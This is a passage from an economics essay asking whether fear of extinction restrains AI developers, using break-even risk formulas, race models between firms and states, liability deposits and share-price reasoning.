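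The effect of company size is harder to assess. The largest fifth of Texas producers barely reacted to the bond requirement, but this is weak evidence that the leading AI companies would not react to tougher liability either, because a producer needed only about $1 million of annual revenue to belong to that fifth. The Superfund results are mixed. Subsidiaries of publicly listed companies cut back most on waste-reducing equipment, but among those companies the response was strongest where the parent was close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. A company as rich as Alphabet might therefore respond less, even if it put its riskiest work in a subsidiary it could afford to lose.

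## Calculations: how much extinction risk a self-interested person might accept

Those studies can't show how much the fear of death alone restrains people, but a calculation can give some idea. Suppose one person could decide alone whether to build a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human. He has no rivals and doesn't care what happens to anyone else. He would still refuse if the AI were certain to kill him. Whether he would refuse a 1% or 20% risk of death depends on what he hopes to gain.

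### The break-even risk

Suppose the AI will either kill everyone or greatly lengthen his life, perhaps by curing ageing. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone, L the number of good years he can expect without it, and M the number he can expect if it succeeds. On average he gains from building it if:

(1 − p) × M > L

The highest risk worth taking is therefore 1 − L/M. If he has 40 years left (L) and would have 1,000 after success (M), that is 96%, because a 4% chance of 1,000 years is worth the same on average as 40 years for certain. If the AI would only double his remaining years, the highest risk worth taking is 50%.

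Few people would take a 96% risk of death on these terms. The formula assumes that he is sure of the reward and values the thousandth year as much as the next one, and relaxing these assumptions makes a large difference:

| What he believes or prefers | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Success brings 1,000 years, all equally valuable | 96% |
| A life 25 times as long is only 5 times as valuable | 80% |
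| Success has only a 10% chance of lengthening his life | 71% |
| He discounts future years at 3% a year | 30% |
| He discounts at 3% and success has only a 10% chance of lengthening his life | 4% |

If he discounts at 3%, he values each year about 3% less than the one before. His remaining 40 years are then worth about 23 years at full value, and 1,000 years are worth about 33, so the extra centuries add only about 10. If he is also unsure of the reward, the break-even risk falls to 4%.

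So the fear of death would strongly restrain someone who is impatient and doubts that AI will cure ageing, but would barely restrain someone who is patient and confident of a cure. People of the second kind are presumably more likely to want to build superintelligence.

### Wealth and longer life

The 96% figure depends entirely on longer life. Extra wealth usually justifies much less risk, according to a model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that the Stanford economist Charles Jones circulated in 2023 and published in a journal the next year. Jones (2023) asks when a society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. He assumes that everyone gains equally and would lose equally, so population size cancels out and the answer is the same for one selfish person as for the whole society.

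In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or six times their annual consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. The growth is worth 10%, so people should keep using the AI. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

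How long they should use the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption levels off. If each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit levels off faster, they should stop after four and a half years, which would make them 57% richer and carry a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, that risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and they should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

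His second version replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% annual chance of dying. A successful AI raises growth to 10%, or even makes consumption infinite at once. It may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking:

| Value of extra consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
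|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds about the same | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Levels off | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Levels off faster | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The second row assumes a limit to how good money can make life, so infinite consumption adds little. If the average American's life now scores 6, infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. That gain would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction, but ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of it anyway, so the acceptable risk is lower. Jones prefers this kind of assumption to the one in the first row, under which a person would accept almost any risk for infinite consumption.

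Longer life has no such limit in the model. Jones explains that it is measured in the same units as the risk of death, so even people who care little for extra consumption would accept a risk of more than one in four to live twice as long.

Founders are already rich, and Jones notes that the rich have less to gain from a gamble on higher living standards. On the assumptions in the second row, someone who consumes 100 times the American average would accept only about a 0.07% chance of extinction for infinite consumption. If success also doubled his life expectancy, he would accept about 25%. A billionaire can't buy another century of life today, so if he gambles with extinction out of self-interest, longevity is a better reason than money. However, Jones's model leaves out power and fame, and a founder's desire for those may not level off as his desire for consumption does.

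Jones's later paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that the rewards would arrive before the dangers. It argues that growth depends on many linked tasks, so the large gains won't come until AI can do nearly all of them. A criminal, however, needs to disrupt only one of those tasks to cause harm. An AI that is excellent at programming but mediocre at everything else might help someone hack a virology laboratory long before it helps anyone cure ageing.

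In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also calculated how much selfish people should spend on reducing the risk. If each American values his life at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and how far spending could reduce it, giving no weight to future generations. On average, the best policy was to spend 8.1% of national income a year. In a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or the spending did little to reduce it.

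This seems to support the objection, since it shows that fear for one's own life can justify enormous precautions. But everyone in the model shares the cost. A founder who paid for the same precautions himself would bear the whole cost and get only his own share of the benefit. Jones concludes that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities".

He also points out that his method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in either case, but many people think extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner raise a related problem in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which is that models like this one base the amount of existential risk humanity should accept on an individual's attitude to consumption. Neither objection applies to a selfish founder, who cares about extinction only because it would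 kill him.

### Whether to launch, and when

The best-known calculation of this kind is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. It compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, since everyone alive today would otherwise die within decades.

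His first model uses the break-even formula with slightly different numbers. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch of superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's annual chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives them another 1,400 years on average. Launching immediately then lengthens the average life as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%.

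This compares launching now with never launching. Someone offered a 90% chance of death would surely ask whether the odds might improve if he waited, so Bostrom's second model lets people choose the date. Waiting a year costs them a 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes, but safety research reduces the extinction risk by a fixed proportion each year. They should launch when another year of research would no longer save more life than the delay costs. Bostrom's formula gives these results:

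| Yearly reduction in extinction risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |

If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the option of waiting lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 19%. When progress is very slow, waiting helps less, and people should accept a much higher risk. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how productive safety research is, and Gan (2026) observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this.

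One of Gan's scenarios suggests that fear of death could be a strong restraint when there is no rival. It uses estimates from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, for a period of very rapid AI progress. Developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of it, which falls to 8% if the developer first spends up to a year on safety research. Losing control would not necessarily kill everyone, but even a selfish person who expects it to kill him should accept a 2.5% chance of dying during the delay to avoid most of the 75% risk.

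In Bostrom's later, more detailed models, discounting future years usually favours waiting. At a 3% rate, the 19% in the table falls to about 15%. People also wait longer if each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. They wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better, although this effect soon reaches a limit.

He then supposes that safety research speeds up once a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can study the system and use it in their work. After a year or so, they will have solved the easier problems and progress will slow again. In many versions of this model, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. In another version, researchers test the system repeatedly, and people wait longer to release it if it keeps failing.

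The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch because they are less likely to survive a delay. If safety improves by 10% a year, his formula implies that someone with 15 years left should launch at a risk of about 38%, and someone with 60 years left at about 13%. An elderly founder acting only for himself would therefore take a larger risk than most of the people he endangers would want.

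Bostrom doesn't conclude that society should accept a 97% risk, or even 19%. He says the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because governments can't simply choose a launch date. A badly designed pause might push development to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, doesn't think this disclaimer is good enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that the disclaimer lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing ahead while denying that he recommends it. Häggström also thinks Bostrom should answer for choosing to study this question first and leaving future generations until later.

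He objects that the analysis counts only people now alive, although many of them care about people who will be born later. He also objects that it measures how long and how well people live but leaves out what they want. He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would say less than 1%, or think you were mad. Finally, he says nobody should take such a risk without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

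When other readers made similar criticisms, Bostrom said he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but he thinks it may be one part of a more complex moral view and is worth studying separately. He also pointed out that voters and governments give little weight to people in the far future, or even to foreigners.

I think the calculation would need at least Häggström's first and third corrections if it were used to guide policy. But the objection about extinction is that self-preservation is enough to make decision-makers careful, and a calculation to test that should leave out their concern for future generations. A selfish founder also doesn't need anyone's consent to decide what is best for himself.

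Häggström's second point, that most people would refuse even a 1% risk, is relevant to the objection. If he is right, fear of death restrains people far more than Bostrom's formula implies. Häggström is guessing and cites no survey, but Bostrom concedes something similar. He says that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and that they might still refuse if the winner also got $10,000. Under the simple formula, they should accept the bet with the extra money. The calculations therefore show only that a person could accept a 19% or even a 96% risk without being suicidal or miscalculating his own interests, not that actual founders would.

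### Why humanity can wait longer than a founder can

Bostrom's founder and society accept the same risk because the society consists only of people who will soon die. The comparison changes if the aim is to protect humanity's whole future. Gan traces the condition for when waiting is worthwhile to Bostrom and to a simple model Binder published in 2021. In Binder's model, superintelligence either kills everyone or secures humanity's future, and the only aim is to maximize the chance of the second outcome.

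Waiting is dangerous here as well, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might end humanity first. Suppose the chance of extinction from such causes is 0.1% a year, and safety research reduces the risk from AI by 10% a year. Humanity should launch when:

risk from AI = yearly risk from waiting ÷ (yearly risk from waiting + yearly rate of safety progress)

This comes to about 1%. The same formula applies to a selfish person, but his risk from waiting is different. He has a 2.5% chance of dying in an average year, mostly from causes that don't threaten humanity, so he should launch when the risk from AI is about 19%. Humanity can wait much longer because it doesn't die of old age.

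Binder noticed that this could make safety research backfire. Suppose a new technique cuts a system's extinction risk from 30% to 15%. The selfish person would have waited at 30% but launches at 15%, so the technique leads him to take a risk fifteen times higher than humanity should accept. Withholding the technique wouldn't necessarily be better, since he might eventually have launched anyway.

The 1% figure depends on valuing humanity's future so highly that deaths during the delay hardly matter. Someone who gives future generations no weight could reject the 1% figure and agree with Bostrom's 19%. For people who care about future generations, the founder's limit is about twenty times too high in this example, even though he would die with everyone else.

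### Small, distant and unavoidable risks

So far the founder has faced one large risk that would kill him at once. Katja Grace's article for AI Impacts gives reasons why he might expect to lose much less from a dangerous decision. One is that he may not know whether his system is the dangerous one. In her example, someone believes that AI will become a threat at some size and thinks there is a 1% chance that the model he is about to deploy has reached it. He cares a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as he cares about his career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to him than losing a tenth of his career, so he deploys the model if cancelling it would damage his career by more than a tenth.

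Extinction may also come decades after the decisions that led to it, as Grace thinks it would in many AI scenarios. A founder with 40 years left would lose only his last ten years to a disaster 30 years from now. If he discounts the future at 3% a year, those ten years make up about 15% of the value of his remaining life. In the meantime he can enjoy whatever the project earns him.

He may also expect other people to create the same danger if he doesn't, in which case holding back would hardly make him safer. Grace points out that this applies even to people who would never have taken the risk if the decision were theirs alone. It may apply to customers as well as founders. She imagines someone choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. He believes that relying on such systems is slowly taking power away from humanity, but his own choice makes almost no difference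 to that, so he hires the AI lawyer and saves $9,900.

Suppose a founder's project has a 1% chance of causing extinction in 30 years, and half of this risk would exist even if he stopped. On the estimates above, his decision to continue adds a 0.5% chance of losing 15% of the value of his remaining life. At $14.2 million for a whole life, his expected loss is about $11,000. Even if he valued his life a hundred times more highly, he would go ahead for a profit of $2 million.

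Abolishing limited liability would not change any of these calculations, because a self-interested person loses the same in an extinction with or without it. It could make him more careful only through the fear of being sued over a smaller accident. The prospect of dying with everyone else gives him a reason to limit the risk he takes, but he may still accept much more risk than is best for everyone else.

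## Race models: why a loss shared by all may restrain nobody

A founder with no rivals can wait for a safer system. If rivals would build the dangerous system anyway, he could lose the prize by waiting and still be killed. Several researchers have modelled this problem, and they reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone restrains developers. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the rival.

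### The cancellation effect

Tan considers two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. One deploys first and becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Let V be the value of the prize, S the share of it that goes to the follower, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is safe, and D the loss that each player suffers if it isn't. On average, the leader gets:

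(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The follower gets:

SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines because the disaster hurts the follower as much as the leader. A player choosing between leading and following subtracts the second line from the first, which leaves:

(1 − 2S)πV − I

D has dropped out, so the size of the disaster makes no difference to the choice. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

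Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, deploying costs $10 billion, the winner takes everything, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The table gives the average result for one player, in billions of dollars:

| | Disaster costs each player 1,000 | Disaster costs each player 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | −130 | −199,930 |
| Follow | −200 | −200,000 |
| Advantage of leading | 70 | 70 |
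| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Both players would be better off if neither deployed. But a player who expects the other to deploy gains 70 by going first, even if the disaster is made a thousand times worse. Economists call this preemption, which means acting early because a rival might otherwise act first.

In this example, leading beats following once the prize is worth more than $12.5 billion, but it beats nobody deploying only if the prize exceeds $262.5 billion. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the disaster costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, the lower figure stays the same and the upper one rises to about $2.5 trillion, so the region grows. The players are no more eager to deploy than before, but there is a wider range of prizes at which they deploy and would have done better if both had waited.

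### Players who think they are safer

A worse disaster does make a player more eager to lead if he thinks his own system is safer than his rival's. Suppose he believes his has an 80% chance of being safe and his rival's only 70%. Leading still gives him −130, but following now gives him −300, because he faces a 30% chance of losing 1,000. His advantage from leading therefore grows from 70 to 170. The extra 100, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is the size of the disaster multiplied by the difference in safety.

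If the disaster means a loss of 10,000, the saviour premium is 1,000, which is far more than the prize. Such a player would deploy even without a prize, because he thinks he is protecting everyone, including himself, from a more dangerous system. Both players can believe this about each other, although at most one of them can be right. Tan reads statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

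This undermines the claim that fear of death will restrain founders. A founder who is terrified of extinction and confident in his own engineers has a stronger motive to race than one who thinks the danger is exaggerated. But by the same formula, if he thought his rival's system had a 90% chance of being safe, his expected loss from following would be only 100, and he would let the rival win. The larger the disaster, the more strongly he would prefer to follow.

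### What the cancellation requires

Tan compares leading with following, so he takes it for granted that somebody will deploy. Let q be the chance that the rival will deploy if the player waits, and suppose that a player who deploys now is sure to be first. In a winner-takes-all race, deploying now is better than waiting only if:

πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D

D drops out only if q is exactly 1. If there is any chance that the rival will hold back too, deploying might cause a disaster that would otherwise never have happened, and the player has to count it. With the same prize and the same 80% chance of safety, a player should deploy only if he is at least this sure that the rival will:

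| Cost of the disaster to each player | Required chance that the rival deploys |
|---|---|
| 350 or less | None: he deploys whatever the rival does |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 96.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.65% |

So a large enough shared loss can restrain a player who is very worried about his rival, but not one whose rival seems certain to deploy.

The cancellation also requires the rival's system to be as dangerous as the player's own. In Tan's model, systems become safer as developers spend longer on safety research. Suppose the rival would deploy if the player waited, but only after more research. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, waiting is better when that research cuts the risk from 20% to below 13%, which takes about 27% more research time under Tan's formula for safety progress. If the loss is 10,000, about 2% more time is enough. A player who expects even a short delay from his rival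 therefore has a reason to wait, and that reason grows stronger as the disaster gets worse.

Tan himself describes a case where D does not cancel. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, because neither side wants to start a war that would destroy both. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. He argues that AGI is different because a country that waits can't expect to be safe. But that depends on whether the country expects its rival to go ahead with AGI anyway, and some countries may come to think about AGI as they think about nuclear war.

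His defence is that the race has already begun, so each side should assume that the other is accelerating. This is a reasonable description of research spending but is less convincing about deployment, because a rival who spends heavily to be able to deploy hasn't necessarily decided to do so regardless of the risk.

The same distinction matters for near misses, meaning incidents that cause limited harm but reveal a danger of far greater harm. Tan predicts that they won't slow the race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs, because otherwise players would only raise their estimates of D. But according to the table, a player who is 80% sure that his rival will deploy should deploy if he puts the loss from disaster at 1,000 and wait if a near miss convinces him that it would be 10,000. If he also thinks the incident has frightened his rival, he has a further reason to wait. If,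 however, each player concludes only that the other's engineers are careless, the saviour premium rises and the incident speeds up the race.

### A deposit that only the leader can lose

A loss that falls only on the leader always counts against deploying, even when the rival is sure to deploy. Tan therefore proposes requiring a company or country to hand over a large deposit before deploying. An independent custodian would hold the money, or the developer would put it into a catastrophe bond, a security whose money pays for a specified disaster if it happens.

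He describes the deposit in two ways that have different effects. In his equations, the leader loses it only if the system turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In his text, the leader loses it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. To remove the leader's advantage of 70, the deposit would have to be this large:

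| | Lost only if the AI is misaligned | Lost for any uncertified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The leader always survives misalignment | 350 | 70 |
| The leader survives one misalignment in ten | 3,500 | 70 |
| Misalignment always means extinction | No deposit is large enough | 70 |

In the first version, the leader has only a 20% chance of losing the deposit, so the deposit must be five times the advantage it has to remove. The last row shows a more serious problem. If misalignment kills the leader, he loses the use of the money anyway, and D already includes everything he owns, so the equations count the deposit twice by adding it to D. This is the same point as the objection that a dead owner has nothing left for a court to take. The second version avoids this problem because the leader loses the money while he is still alive.

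Tan argues that a penalty aimed at smaller disasters would also deter developers from risking extinction, because they can't tell in advance which kind of disaster a misaligned system would cause. This is another case of the spillover from ordinary accidents, and it supports the middle row of the table better than the last row. If a developer thought he had a one in ten chance of surviving a misalignment, the threat of losing his deposit would deter him only a tenth as much as if he were sure to survive.

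If the rival is certain to deploy, a possible shared loss of a million does not restrain the leader, but the certain loss of 70 removes his reason to go first. Legal penalties could therefore matter in a race even when the worst case would kill everyone, if the developer has to pay before the disaster.

But a deposit of 70 would work only for a small prize. If AGI were worth $10 trillion, the leader's advantage would be $7.99 trillion, and the deposit would have to match it. Tan accepts that a player might willingly forfeit the money for total dominance. A certificate would also be of little use if nobody knew how to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. And if only one country demanded deposits, its companies might stop to protect their deposits while foreign rivals went ahead.

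Tan wants to go further than removing the advantage of leading, so that players deploy only when the two of them together would gain. Under his equations, this requires a deposit of 2D, or 2,000 in the example. He admits that nobody could provide collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin. The version in his text would need only 400 to reach the same standard. But both figures count only the two players' losses. They leave out roughly four-fifths of the world's people if the players are the United States and China, and almost everybody if the players are two companies.

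He also suggests sharing the prize, perhaps through a treaty that would give the loser part of the winner's profits. If the loser got about 44% of the $100 billion, leading would be no better than following. Unlike the deposit, this would reduce the fear of losing. The plan depends on the loser believing that a winner with overwhelming power would still hand over the money.

### Models in which a shared disaster can restrain

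Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that countries racing to build superintelligence face a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each player prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but races if the other races. They give illustrative payoffs of 10 to each country if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which would contradict their explanation.)

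With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections don't have to be perfect, because each country would cheat only if it thought the other was cheating. The 11% follows from numbers they chose for illustration, but in general, the worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence each side needs that the other will hold back.

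Katzke and Futerman start from a belief held by people who want the United States to race, that the first country with superintelligence could overpower every other military. If so, they argue, a superintelligence that escaped control could overpower the country that built it. Rivals might also attack the project before it succeeded, and a government that did succeed might use the system to dominate its own citizens. A country that expects superintelligence to bring such a military advantage should therefore expect these dangers too.

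Inspections can also reveal military secrets, which is one reason countries sign so few arms control treaties. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence might be an exception because a project would need enormous data centres that rivals could see, and because inspectors could distinguish the project from ordinary commercial AI. The second reason looks doubtful because companies hoping to build superintelligence sell each more capable system along the way, so inspectors would have to identify a dangerous project among commercial ones.

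Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, give an exact condition for which dilemma applies. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. A country that develops at normal speed against an accelerating rival has a chance x of winning, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both pay an expected cost c for the danger this creates. They face a prisoner's dilemma if:

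(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains on average by accelerating, before counting the danger. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. One country's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival develops normally | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Develop normally | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerate | 84 − c | 60 − c |

In the right-hand column, accelerating adds 24 whatever the value of c, because both countries bear that loss anyway. This is the cancellation Tan describes. In the left-hand column, accelerating adds 24 − c, so the shared danger counts in full. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 50, each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. But mutual acceleration is stable at any value of c, so even when a large shared danger makes cooperation possible, two countries that distrust each other may both accelerate.

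The cancellation in the right-hand column also depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it might add some. If two reckless projects were more dangerous than one, a country would have some reason to hold back even after its rival had accelerated.

Their extended model shows how the incentive to accelerate could grow as AGI approaches. Countries develop AI over many rounds and earn something in each, with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. In the earlier case where c is 10, accelerating against a restrained rival adds 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, both countries can still stay at normal speed, provided that this earns each of them about 1.6 more per round than breaking away would. If the chance is 50%, normal speed has to earn 14 more. Careful work may well pay better while AGI is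 distant, for example because customers avoid unreliable systems, but that advantage is less likely to be enough when AGI is close. Tan expects a similar last-minute sprint, even between countries that can monitor each other perfectly.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, goes further and finds that a country may pause even when its rival keeps racing. In their model, the winner of a race has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a winner that paused for safety has none. The cost of losing control, C, is measured against the benefit of winning safely, so a C of 2 means that the disaster is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, when both have a fairly clear idea of what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give:

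| Cost of losing control (C) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race, which they call "Preemption" |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects ("Trust") |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |

The fourth outcome, "Subversion", can occur when one country is ahead. Suppose the leading country has an 88% chance of winning if both follow the same policy. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it would probably win anyway, but the other country races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Pausing may therefore be easiest for a country with a comfortable lead and hardest for the country trying to catch up.

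In this model, the shared loss gives a country a reason to pause even when its rival is certain to race. When two evenly matched countries both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one of them pauses, it still has an 18% chance of winning, and it wins safely, so the overall chance of catastrophe falls to about 12%. A country that fears losing control enough will give up most of its chance of winning for that reduction.

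But this means that "pausing" in the model is slow, perfectly safe development. A country that had stopped altogether couldn't win 18% of the time, and its restraint wouldn't make the rival's system any safer. The 8.9 threshold is therefore weak evidence that a country would stop while its rival raced. The 1.6 threshold is more persuasive because it requires only that countries prefer mutual caution to racing ahead of a cautious rival.

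The 15% is also a rough guess. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Those researchers were estimating the total danger from advanced AI, but the model's figure should cover only the additional danger from racing, which might be much smaller if careful development is also risky.

All these thresholds fall if the loser would be reasonably well off. When the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, Roussel and colleagues' threshold for mutual restraint drops from 1.6 to 0.8. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, and that racing is in nobody's interest once its dangers are counted. If countries came to believe this, a much smaller disaster would be enough to restrain them.

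### When more companies join

The models so far have two players, usually thought of as the United States and China. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies instead. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the chance of disaster if it wins. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, the industry puts more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be dangerous.

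They identify a critical market size above which a company that achieves AGI loses on average, rather than gains, because its system is so likely to be unsafe. The companies keep racing anyway, for much the same reason as in Tan's model. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

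Tan's payoffs can illustrate the cutoff, although Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a different model. Suppose two companies could each spend enough on safety to have a 95% chance of success, but four could each reach only 90%. With a prize of 100, a cost of 10 and a loss of 1,000 from a disaster, being first is worth 35 with two companies and −20 with four. Being beaten is worth −50 with two and −100 with four, so each company still prefers to be first. The critical size in this example is between two and four.

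In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more computing power or money always speeds up AGI, but its effect on safety reverses at the critical size. In a small market, richer companies can afford more safety, so a government that limited computing power could make the outcome more dangerous. The same limit might help in a crowded market. The researchers suggest that a cautious public project could also help in some circumstances, because private companies might respond by becoming more careful.

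This response to other players' caution is an important difference from Tan's model, where the rival deploys regardless. If one company could prove that it would slow down, its competitors would slow down too, and all of them might gain. The models can also explain why a company would keep racing while supporting a law that binds everyone, without assuming that it is lying about the danger.

Adding competitors doesn't increase the danger in every model. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively irresponsible*, found that the main danger comes from having a second competitor, and that adding more reduces recklessness. In that model, all players end up taking the same amount of risk even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels of risk are stable. Polborn helped write both papers, so the contrast probably comes from different assumptions rather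 than an oversight. This contrast is a reason to be cautious about claims that merging AI companies would make them safer.

### Companies and states in the same race

Companies and states can face the same formula and still behave differently, because they count different things as their own loss. On the earlier figures, the 1,000 people who control a leading AI company would lose about $1.26 trillion in an extinction, while a US government that gave full weight to every American life would count a loss of about $4.8 quadrillion. Suppose each has one rival, a 20% chance of causing extinction and a $10 billion cost of deployment. The inequality for waiting then gives:

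| Player | Prize | Deploys if the rival is at least this likely to |
|---|---|---|
| Company that fears losing the prize | $100 billion | 72% |
| Government that fears losing the prize | $20 trillion | 98% |
| Government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction | $20 trillion | 20% |

The company has much less to lose, so a larger prize could easily outweigh its potential loss. If AGI were worth more than about $330 billion to the people in control of the company, they would deploy it even if they were sure that nobody else would. The government would do the same only if the prize were more than $1 quadrillion. As before, these figures may understate how much the company's leaders value their own lives and overstate how much officials care about every citizen.

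The third row gives the main reason to expect states to race. A company that loses to a rival may go bankrupt, but its founders will still be alive and probably rich. If success cured ageing, they might even get the treatment from the winner, so hoping to live longer gives them a reason to want AGI soon but little reason to build it first. A government, however, might fear that a victorious rival would conquer or permanently dominate its country. Katzke and Futerman assume that states rank that outcome as low as human extinction.

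A government with these preferences would deploy if its own chance of losing control were lower than the chance that its rival would deploy, and making extinction worse would hardly change this. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks that its own project has a 10% chance of escaping control and that China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence if the United States doesn't, so it goes ahead. If a Chinese project would be equally risky, going ahead raises the chance of human extinction from 2% to 10% but lowers the chance of an outcome the US government considers intolerable from 20% to 10%.

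*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper from October 2026, similarly suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind.

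Companies usually have more rivals than states do, and this can matter as much as a state's fear of conquest. The company in the table would wait if it had one rival with a 20% chance of deploying. With six such rivals deciding independently, the chance of at least one deploying would be 74%, and the company would deploy. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. A sign that one was about to deploy could make the others rush, while a believable promise to wait could calm several at once.

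A company also has a better chance of seeing its domestic rivals stop, because one government can make them all stop by law. No authority can do that to the United States and China, so they would need a treaty and a way to check that each was keeping it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post that disputes the usual case for racing, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calling the idea of a safety treaty "fanciful". If officials on both sides believe him, each side will expect the other to race, and the trust dilemma will end as badly as a prisoner's dilemma.

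The two races also affect each other. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single decision-maker, though they admit that elections and other domestic contests complicate this. A government could use liability or deposits to slow its companies, but it would have little reason to if it feared losing to another country more than it feared the companies' accidents. It might even protect them from liability to help them win.

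## Markets and leaders: conduct when everyone would share the loss

The race models depend on guesses about what each player believes. Prices and public decisions give some evidence of those beliefs. Investors could in principle restrain a dangerous company by selling its shares, but the risk of extinction gives them almost no reason to do so.

### Why share prices leave out extinction

Suppose an investor can buy a share in an AI company or a share in a food company. Either will pay $100 next year if nothing goes wrong. Ignoring interest, the most he should pay for each is:

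| What might go wrong | AI company share | Food company share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | $100 |
| 10% chance that everyone dies | $90 | $90 |
| 10% chance of an accident that bankrupts only the AI company | $90 | $100 |

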